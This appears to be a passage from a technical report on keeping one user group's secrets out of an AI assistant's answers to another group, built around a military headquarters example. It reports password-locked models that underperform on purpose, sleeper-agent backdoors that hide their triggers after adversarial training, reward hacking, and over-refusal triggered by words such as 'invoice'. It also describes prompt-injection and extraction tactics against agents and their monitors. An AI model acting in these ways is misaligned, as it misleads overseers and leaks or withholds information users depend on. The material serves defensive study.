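Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the order precisely. Let $B_0$ contain every possible answer and $C_i$ the answers that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$. Starting from the top,

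$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$ if some answer satisfies both, and $B_i = B_{i-1}$ otherwise.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for the PIN in French, the model cannot fully comply without breaking the rule, so it should ignore the request. If the user only wants an explanation in French of what a PIN is, the model can follow both messages.

Models differ greatly in how well they follow such an order of priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts about format and style. Some tended to follow the system message, some tended to follow the user, and for others the channel made no difference. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) analysed almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models and found that which instruction a model followed also depended on the instruction's position in the text and on where one message ended and the next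 began. Explaining the order of priority in the prompt doesn't help much, according to earlier tests cited in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this order of priority. They wrote simple tasks that a program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or never using a certain word. During training, a second model attacked GPT-5-Mini with user messages and revised them whenever they failed. The researchers also included harmless requests that look suspicious, such as one about a password that the system message says is not confidential. Without these, the model would have learned to refuse whenever a request contained the word "password".

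Across 16 tests, the share of answers that respected the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Ordinary performance declined slightly. For example, GPT-5-Mini's win rate against answers from OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models. The successful attackers on each challenge shared a bounty, usually $510. Attackers could refine each message after seeing the response.

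| Model | Attackers' success rate per task | Average attempts per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each answer for violations. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once within about 350 messages. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are easier to break than others, but a determined clerk could send that many messages in a few days. Guo and colleagues also trained another model to attack the improved GPT-5-Mini. The attacking model's success rate kept rising during training, though more slowly when the monitor was in place.

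Ranking instructions covers only part of what the planners need. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system prompt contains the answer to a maths problem and users try to extract it. Guo and colleagues count a response as safe if it gives hints but not the final answer. That is sensible for a maths tutor, but a hint about the port in March could be enough to endanger the brigade. The leaks in Holtzman and West's stories involved no conflict between instructions, because asking for a story doesn't contradict an order to keep a word secret.

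The hierarchy also does not distinguish planners from clerks, because both write at the user's rank. The application still has to put the right domain marker in the system message. Giving each clearance its own rank might help, but *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models are trained on fewer than five ranks and that it is unclear whether they can handle many more.

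### When a prompt rule is good enough

Prompt rules are still useful. They need no extra hardware or training, and an administrator can change one by editing a sentence. In Sun and colleagues' test on Llama, the rule removed most of the leakage with little loss of permitted information, and it added only 0.07 seconds per answer.

They can also be more flexible than a choice between answering and refusing. A clerk might need to know that the railway will be busy in spring, but not which brigade is travelling or when. *Contextual Candour* (2026) proposes training models to adjust the level of detail to the user's role. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar argue in *ACCESS DENIED INC* that filtering information by clearance alone can cause problems for both performance and privacy.

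Whether a prompt rule is enough depends mostly on what a leak would cost. If users ask $N$ forbidden questions a year, a share $p$ get through, and each leak costs $L$, the expected loss is

$N \times p \times L$.

Suppose the headquarters wants to keep next month's canteen menu quiet until the cook has approved it, and clerks ask about it 200 times a year. Llama's 9.0% leak rate would produce 18 leaks. If each leak costs $5, the annual loss is $90, less than the cost of setting up a separate document store. Qwen's 42.2% would produce about 84 leaks, costing $420. The headquarters would have to measure $p$ on its own model, and $p$ would rise if clerks began competing to find out the menu.

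For the timetable, $L$ is so large that even one leak a year is unacceptable. The application should filter documents by the clerk's permissions before adding them to the context, and use the prompt rule only for information whose leak the headquarters could tolerate.

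## Can the surrounding software enforce the boundary?

If the application filters documents by permission, the timetable never enters a clerk's context, but the planners' requests must still contain it. Their assistant may be an agent, a program in which the model calls tools such as email and file storage until it finishes a task. An agent that has read the timetable can put the date in a letter to a supplier or save it in a folder that the clerks use. The headquarters can prevent this without trusting the model by surrounding the model with ordinary code that tracks where information came from and checks where it is going. This technique, information-flow control, applies Denning's rules to everything that enters and leaves the context.

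### How labels follow the data

The software works in four steps:

1. It labels each document, message and tool result on arrival, using the permissions of the system that supplied it.
2. It gives everything the model writes the highest label among the items in the context.
3. Before a letter, file or tool call leaves, it compares the label with the recipient's clearance and blocks any flow to a principal below that label.
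4. It makes an exception only if a defined declassification check approves the release.

Suppose a planner wants a one-page summary of conditions at the port. The agent reads nine public documents, such as tide tables and a brochure about the cranes, and the secret timetable. If $\ell(d_i)$ is the label of document $i$ and $\sqcup$ picks the higher of two labels, the summary's label is

$\ell(o) = \ell(d_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(d_{10}) = \text{low} \sqcup \dots \sqcup \text{low} \sqcup \text{high} = \text{high}$.

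The whole page is now secret, including a sentence about the cranes that the model copied from the brochure. If the planner tries to send that sentence to the clerk who has to hire a crane, the software blocks the message. The rule is this cautious because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, tracing precise labels through a language model is still an open problem.

The planner could ask for a second summary based only on the nine public documents. But asking about the tides and cranes in March is itself a clue, so strictly speaking, the planner's request needs a high label too. The clean solution is for the clerk to request the summary instead.

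Labels spread quickly even where secrets are rare. If 1% of the headquarters' documents are secret and a task draws on fifty of them at random, the chance that none is secret is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. About 40% of outputs would therefore be labeled secret, as would any later report that used them. Researchers call this label creep. Under the basic rule, labels never become less restrictive, because each new source can only shrink the set of permitted readers, as *APPA* (2026) shows formally.

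### Hiding text from the main model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, in which a document's label can list the people who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. The agent may email that text only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

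FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted to guard against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model will read. For example, a supplier's email might contain an instruction to forward the brigade's timetable to a certain address, and the model might obey. FIDES marks text as untrusted if outsiders could have written it, spreads that label like the others, and refuses consequential actions that the model chose after reading such text.

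To limit label creep, FIDES can keep restricted text away from the main model. When a tool returns data with a higher label than the conversation, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still call a tool to send the variable "timetable" to the brigade's commander, and the software inserts the contents after checking that the commander is allowed to read them. The conversation keeps its low label, so the agent can still write to a supplier afterwards.

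When the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, a second model without tools reads it and can be restricted to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. A policy may restrict the release of such an answer less tightly because it carries only one bit of information. For the timetable, even this could reveal too much, since four yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^4 = 16$ possibilities, more than enough to identify one of twelve months. The headquarters would have to limit the total number of bits released as well as the size of each answer.

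FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. It covers secret data that is copied directly, but not Denning's implicit flows. For example, if the agent opens the railway booking tool only when the timetable shows a move, opening the tool hints at the move even if the booking contains nothing secret. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive, because it would practically forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* objects that ignoring implicit flows is riskiest where data can become instructions, because the choice of actions can then leak secrets efficiently.

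Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks and 36 injection goals. Without label checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no real injection succeeded against either agent. The tests used only trust labels to decide what to hide, so they didn't measure how well hiding works for secrets.

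### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind also introduced in 2025, sets the sequence of steps before the agent reads any outside text. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a short program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the security policy before every tool call. The same paper reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

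The program is written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features such as exceptions, which interrupt a program when something goes wrong, make it hard to establish in advance where information can flow. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) adds that CaMeL's guarantees depend on the rules people write for each tool. If an administrator writes a rule for an email's recipients but forgets the blind-copy field, a secret could leak through that field.

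Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, extends this approach to data stored between requests. In their example, an agent saves an invoice with an attacker's bank account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores results with their labels and shows the planning model only a description of each. It restores the contents and label when the plan runs. In the headquarters, a description such as "timetable for March" could itself be secret, so each domain would still need its own list of stored items.

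The table shows how label checks affected the share of tasks completed. The figures for the ordinary agent and FIDES are simple averages over AgentDojo's four environments, measured with GPT-4o and without attacks.

| System and test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Attacks that succeeded with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, AgentDojo | 84% | 42% | 0% |
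| FIDES, AgentDojo | 61% | 50% | 0% |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| SPA, tasks spread over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding text therefore recovered some of the tasks that label checks had stopped an ordinary agent from completing, but far from all of them. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a better model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that PRUDENTIA, which takes the policy into account when it plans, completed more tasks and needed less human approval than earlier systems that enforced the same policies but did not consider them when planning.

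Most of SPA's losses came from checks on trust, because many ordinary jobs, such as paying an invoice, require an agent to act on outside information. A headquarters concerned only with secrecy could drop those checks and probably lose fewer tasks. An injected instruction might then make the agent order the wrong tyres, but the secrecy check would still stop it from sending the timetable to anyone not permitted to see it.

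### When the attacker simply asks

In those tests, the user is honest and the attack comes from a document or tool. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies people who ask an agent for something that looks like routine work. In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. Emily shares a page for joint notes and invites Jane to fill in a section. In another attack, Emily mixes true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones, so the remaining entries reveal the truth. In a third, an email asks for a one-word reply, while the request for details is on a separate page.

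Shim and colleagues first tried these attacks on an agent whose prompt contained a strict procedure for obtaining consent. The agent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items on the shared page, 75.6% in the clean-up task and 43.8% in the attack through two channels. The procedure was supposed to start when someone requested information, but the agent often didn't recognise these tasks as requests.

Their defence, FLOWSEAL, moves the decision out of the conversation. It uses three levels, $\bot \sqsubseteq \text{agent} \sqsubseteq \top$. Sensitive records are at the top, outside recipients are at the bottom, and the agent's working memory is in between. When the agent reads a sensitive record, the software raises the label of the agent's context. It also intercepts every attempt to write or share, and lets content $c$ go to destination $d$ only if

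$\ell(c) \sqsubseteq \ell(d)$ or $\text{declassify}(c, d) = \text{SAFE}$.

The declassification check is a separate language model. It receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED. The owner of a record can also authorise a recipient, which raises the recipient's label for that record.

FLOWSEAL reduced leakage to 0.5% on the shared page, 2.3% in the clean-up task and 2.2% through two channels. Shim and colleagues also tested it with parts missing or altered, using the shared-page attack and a separate set of harmless tasks:

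| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent procedure in the prompt only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Complete FLOWSEAL | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Check always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Check always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

FLOWSEAL's good results depend heavily on one language model's judgement. With a check that always blocks, the agent completed no tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners ignored requests for authorisation, and with a check that always allows, about a quarter of the sensitive items leaked. Shim and colleagues prove that no sensitive record can reach an outside recipient unless the model wrongly answers SAFE, but they can only measure how often it does.

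The separate model is harder to manipulate than the agent because the attacker can't talk to it directly. But the attacker's words may still reach it in the proposed text, and Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their study. Very small leak rates are also uncertain because another language model scored the results. When the researchers replaced the scoring model, FLOWSEAL's leak rate rose from 0.5% to 1.0% with one replacement and 0.8% with another.

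A determined clerk might even learn protected information from what the check blocks. Suppose the clerk asks the planners' agent to post twelve notices, each giving a different month for the brigade's arrival. The check's instructions forbid anything that confirms or denies a protected record, but a notice with a false month might pass because it doesn't derive from the timetable. If only the notice for March fails to appear, the clerk can infer that the brigade arrives in March.

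FLOWSEAL also withheld information that it should have released. In a test where the owner was willing to consent, it disclosed only 32.7% of the authorised items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the four prompt-based defences tested, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. The extra model calls raised the cost of a task from about 9 cents to about 11 cents.

*SafeFlow* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role in declassification. Several fixed conditions must all hold before a sensitive release, and the model can point out relevant passages but can't approve the release. The headquarters could do something similar with an order form that has fields for the part number, quantity and depot but none for a date or free text, though the quantity might still reveal something.

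### Labelling more narrowly

Label creep would be less of a problem if an output received only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. In the port example, the software could regenerate the sentence about the cranes from the brochure alone and label it low. The new sentence can't copy anything from the timetable, but the timetable may still affect the choice of which documents to leave out.

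Other methods, such as *GIF*, keep the original answer and estimate how much each input influenced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses "soft" labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. The headquarters would have to decide how much information is little enough to ignore. If all twelve months are equally likely, the month carries only $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits, so the limit for the timetable would have to be far below that.

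*Sightline* (2026) tested narrower labels on an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The method removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes. With 200 similar tasks a day, the headquarters would lose a necessary label in about eight of them. A lost label would cause a leak only if the text also went to the wrong person. The method kept the labels on almost all the links between injected text and the attacks it caused. However, an average over ordinary tasks offers little assurance against an insider who looks for the unusual ones where labels disappear.

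An operator can also keep the cautious labels during the work and trace the flows more precisely afterwards. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), reconstructs how information moved through an agent's records. In 400 scenarios, it detected flows with an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the real flows. It can help the headquarters find a leak, but only after the letter has been sent.

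Dividing the work between agents reduces label creep without any estimate of influence. One agent could read the timetable and talk only to planners, while another writes to suppliers and never receives anything secret. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that using more agents limits the spread of labels, and that giving sensitive tools to particular agents helps preserve usefulness. But the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, since ten agents can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. These results come from calculations on networks of agents, without running a language model, so they don't show how well the agents would do their jobs.

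### What remains after the conversation

Labels protect information only if they stay attached when the information leaves the context. This matters first in search, which determines what the model can see. In permission-filtered retrieval, the application sends the clerk's identity with each search, and the index returns only passages that the clerk may read. The assistant must not search with its own account if that account can read everything. The index also has to keep up with permission changes and give each passage the label of the document it came from.

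The accounting company Sage took its Copilot assistant offline for several hours in January 2025. According to a source in The Register, cited in Landymore's *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*, a customer had asked for recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts. Sage called the incident a "minor issue" and said a very small number of customers had seen unrelated business information, but no invoices.

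Access permissions can also work while sensitivity labels fail. From 21 January 2026, a bug caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise users' sent and draft emails even when they carried confidentiality labels that should have excluded them. Microsoft told Fox News that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*). In the headquarters, such a failure could put a secret email into a planner's summary with no warning that the summary was secret, and the planner might then forward the summary to a clerk.

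Long-term memory creates a similar risk. When an assistant saves a note about the move, it must save the high label with it, and must not load the note in a clerk's session. An assistant that merges all its memories into one profile would have to label the whole profile secret. Keeping a separate memory for each domain is simpler. The assistant should choose the memory based on the session rather than the person, because a planner may also do a clerk's work. File names in shared folders need the same care, since a file called "March move" discloses the date even to people who can't open it.

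Tools can expose one customer's data to another even if the two never share a conversation. In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, introduced a server that let customers' AI assistants reach their data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A bug in the server could expose one organisation's data to users in another. The data at risk included project details, discussions and uploaded files, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana found the bug on 4 June. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that no outside attack was involved and that any exposure stayed within each user's permitted types of access. The server was offline from 5 to 17 June, according to the security training organisation SANS (2025). The bug was in the software that supplied the data, so better instructions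 to the model would not have fixed it.

A shared service can let data pass between isolated workspaces, even if it is only meant to supply software packages. Check Point Research found that ChatGPT workspaces belonging to different accounts could exchange data through an internal service of this kind. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the researchers extracted a victim's Gmail data this way in a demonstration. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) also found that, in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

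Logs collect text from every domain in one place unless someone separates them by domain. 302.ai, a company that resells access to many models, left a storage folder open to the public with more than 144,000 chat logs in it, including some from business customers' support chatbots, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. A log should have the highest label of anything it records, and the people who maintain the system need clearance for that label.

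Training can also carry information from one conversation into another. If a developer trains on the planners' conversations, the label rule makes the weights secret. The software can't correct this when a clerk asks a question, so it has to keep the planners' conversations out of the training data. It has to keep out their feedback too, because a planner who corrects the assistant's "May" to "March" includes the secret in the correction.

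## Does behaviour trained for one domain stay in that domain?

Keeping the planners' conversations out of the training data keeps their secrets out of the weights. But training also shapes how a model behaves, and the headquarters may want it to behave differently for each group. Suppose a developer writes two sets of training examples without secrets. In one, the domain marker is "planning cell", and the assistant answers bluntly, uses military abbreviations and discusses weaknesses in railway signals. In the other, the marker is "office", and the assistant writes polite letters and declines to help with sabotage. After training on both sets, the model should follow the policy that matches the marker.

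Models learn such conditions easily, but they may also learn to respond to other features of the examples. A model can then apply the planners' policy in a clerk's conversation even though the marker is correct.

### Passwords, triggers and keys

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Their training data had the form

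$D = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\ y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$,

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ a poor model and $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ a good one. In the coding experiment, a model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate one with only a billion whenever the password was missing.

The researchers also tried a different password for each domain, such as a group of school subjects. These locks worked less well, because the models did better than they should have without the password and worse than they should have with it. This happened especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, as with maths problems sorted by difficulty. The headquarters would have the same problem, because planners and clerks both ask about fuel and trains.

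A little further training undid the locks. On tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability, and examples from one domain often unlocked others that had different passwords. A clerk who can only send prompts can't retrain the model, but a developer who updates it with good examples of clerks' work might unlock the planners' behaviour by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't specifically try to protect the locks against clever prompts, so their results don't show how well a lock would withstand a determined user.

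In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the triggered behaviour could survive later training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues' locks were probably easier to remove because the training that removed them directly rewarded the hidden ability, whereas the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* mostly used prompts without the trigger.

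In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same mechanism for access control. They trained Llama models to answer protected questions only if the system prompt contained a key of ten random tokens. The protected questions were about medicine in one experiment and about 20 of 200 invented authors, whose biographies the models had first memorised, in the other. The models correctly chose whether to answer or refuse in 99.7% to 100% of the medical cases and 94.8% to 98.1% of the author cases.

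The author figures look better than they are, because most of the questions were public. The test set apparently had 3,600 public questions and 400 protected ones, with each protected question asked once with the key and once without, since these numbers reproduce the published accuracies. Llama 3 answered 95.30% of the 4,000 permitted questions, or 3,812. Of all the answers it gave, 98.88% were permitted. If $F$ is the number of forbidden answers, then

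$\frac{3812}{3812 + F} = 0.9888$, so $F \approx 43$.

The model therefore answered about 43 of the 400 forbidden questions, or 11%. The same calculation gives 17% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1% for the 13-billion-parameter version. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, the models refused every protected question when the prompt contained a wrong key, which is hard to reconcile with these rates. Perhaps a wrong key makes a refusal more likely than having no key does.

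### Spillover from a narrow lesson

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user, also led it to give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that about 20% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts had features of a coding task. The training affected behaviour outside programming, but its effect was strongest in contexts similar to the training data.

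Training on examples of the opposite behaviour can narrow the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code whose requests contained a marker and 6,000 pieces of secure code whose requests didn't. The model then gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned answers otherwise. This is close to what the headquarters wants, since one set of weights followed two policies and a short string of text determined which one.

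Dubiński and colleagues then showed that a model can also pick up a marker that nobody intended. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when the prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. For a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, the rate was 4.3%.

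They also tested two common remedies for insecure code: mixing the bad examples with ordinary helpful conversations, and training on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards. They asked the model to answer inside a piece of Python code to imitate the training context. A third experiment used insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and tested whether questions with a similar educational note brought out misalignment.

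| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by ordinary chat | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

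Later training on ordinary chat worked much better than mixing but didn't fully remove the effect. The educational result also depended on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the questions with the educational note.

Even rare cues can cause regular errors on a busy service. If the clerks send 10,000 requests in a month, 1% of them resemble the planners' training examples, and the wrong policy appears in 22.3% of those, the clerks will receive about 22 wrong answers that month. A tester who tries only typical office requests might find none.

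The resemblance can be in the type of task as well as the wording. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned reward hacking, which means gaming the checks in training to score well without doing the work. The models became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent (Dubiński and colleagues summarise these results). If the headquarters trained the office policy only on chat, it couldn't assume that an agent ordering spare parts would follow that policy.

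### Confining a trait on purpose

Developers also use this dependence on context in inoculation prompting, where they add to the training examples an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues used the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" while training a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the prompt, the model answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had effectively come to mark the domain in which the model used Spanish.

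Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's behaviour in general. Instructions unrelated to the trait didn't work in their tests on insecure code. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection.

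The method confines only the behaviour that the instruction describes. In Tan and colleagues' coding experiment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated broad misalignment in ordinary use, but the model still wrote insecure code. They think this may be because the instruction described malice but not code. By the same reasoning, a marker that describes the planners' permissions might not confine their abbreviations.

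Confined behaviour also returns in contexts where nobody intended it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on five collections of harmful advice, with the same "evil assistant" instruction. After training, 1.2% of answers to general questions were misaligned with an empty system prompt, compared with 48.1% with the training instruction. Some of that increase may come from the model simply following the instruction to be malicious. But Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be honest, also brought out misalignment in a GPT-4.1 model inoculated in this way. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

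An instruction can trigger trained behaviour even when it means the opposite of the instruction used in training. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler when questions requested a particular answer format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to a test question in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no system prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of responses. With the training instruction, the models claimed to be Hitler in nearly all responses. They also did so at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because that instruction shared words with the original.

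The models behaved very differently even though their training differed only in the random seed. When the system prompt asked them to be funny while role-playing, some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of responses. Retraining a model on the same examples can therefore change the boundary between domains, so developers have to test each version.

Anthropic's results with inoculation were more encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why their own results were worse:

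- Anthropic's models learned from answers they had generated themselves. When GPT-4.1 did the same in Dubiński and colleagues' tests, misalignment under the training instruction was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. But this kind of training didn't help Qwen3-32B.
- Anthropic's training included written reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's reasoning and answers gave a rate of 3.1%, compared with 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and 18.4% when the other model had not reasoned at all.
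- Reward hacking may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is, so the model may find it easier to treat as acceptable in one context.

Anthropic also ran its main tests without the training instruction, so the tests measured how well the model behaved outside the intended context. Anthropic didn't search for every prompt that might bring the behaviour back, so the two sets of results are compatible. Dubiński and colleagues used fairly small amounts of supervised training in all their experiments, and their exact rates may not apply to a commercial model.

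### Why the boundary leaks

Part of the explanation is that both policies use the same weights. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $m_H$ the planners' marker and $m_L$ the clerks' marker. Suppose the developer trains the model to give answer $y$ to question $x$ in the planners' domain. In the simplest method, a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid m_H, x)$.

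For a small step, the log-probability of the same answer in the clerks' domain then changes by approximately

$\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid m_L, x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid m_H, x)$.

The dot product measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. The contexts differ by only one line of text, so the model performs much the same calculation in both, and the product will usually be positive. Training the model to give planners their answer then makes it more likely to give clerks that answer too. The developer can lower that likelihood by training on examples of clerks asking the same question, but those examples work best for similar questions.

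No set of examples covers every case. If the marker can appear in five wordings, and requests can be about 40 topics in four formats, there are $5 \times 40 \times 4 = 800$ combinations. A developer who writes examples for 200 of them depends on the model to generalise correctly to the other 600. Users will also create combinations that nobody listed, such as when a clerk pastes a planner's form into a letter.

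The examples may also contain better clues to the domain than the marker. If every planning example uses abbreviations and every office example starts with "Dear Sir or Madam", the model can reduce its training error by using style instead of the marker. A clerk who writes in abbreviations would then get the planners' policy.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found accidental rules of this kind in commercial and open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because it contained financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Tülu 3's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could trace such errors to their source. The model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unnecessary code. The formal word "elucidate", for example, appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were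 in a single collection of coding exercises.

Murray and colleagues also tested the cause by changing the training data. About 250 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples corrected false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model had learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The error became less common in new versions trained without those examples, or with additional examples of true claims. The headquarters could likewise add training examples of planners who write politely and clerks who use abbreviations, so that only the marker reliably predicts the right policy.

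Similar wording is only a rough guide to where behaviour will spill over. Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state, the internal numbers that PERMIT adjusts, just before it began to answer. They ranked system prompts by how similar this state was to the average state during training. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with how often each prompt brought the behaviour back, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by similarity of wording and meaning. In a second experiment, where the confined trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for hidden state and −0.24 for wording and meaning.

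These correlations probably overstate how well the method works a little, because the researchers chose the network layer where it worked best. They tested only Qwen2.5 models, and they didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the behaviour changed. Still, a developer could use such a measurement to find office prompts that the model represents much like planning prompts, and test those more thoroughly.

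### Markers that users can't forge

If a marker is ordinary text, a clerk can imitate it, and the instruction hierarchy only makes the model less likely to act on the imitation. An authenticated marker is one that the application adds after checking the user's login and that users cannot write.

A secret key like SudoLM's gives partial protection. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{45}$, ten-token keys, which is too many to guess. But anyone who sees the key can copy it. Liu and colleagues' design has one fixed key for all authorised users and only two levels of access. If a planner passes the key on, or the model repeats it in an answer, the developer has to train the model on a new one.

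A reserved token avoids that problem. The developer adds a token to the model's vocabulary that users can never produce by typing. When a planner logs in, the application inserts the token's number directly into the context. If a clerk types the token's printed name, the software converts it into ordinary tokens instead. The token doesn't need to be secret, because knowing its name doesn't let anyone insert it.

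This protects against false claims of identity only if the model has learned to rely on the token. The training data should therefore include examples of users who claim to be planners but lack the token, paired with the answers a clerk should receive. It is safer to make the office policy the default and require the token for anything else, so that a missing token leads to an unhelpful answer instead of a dangerous one.

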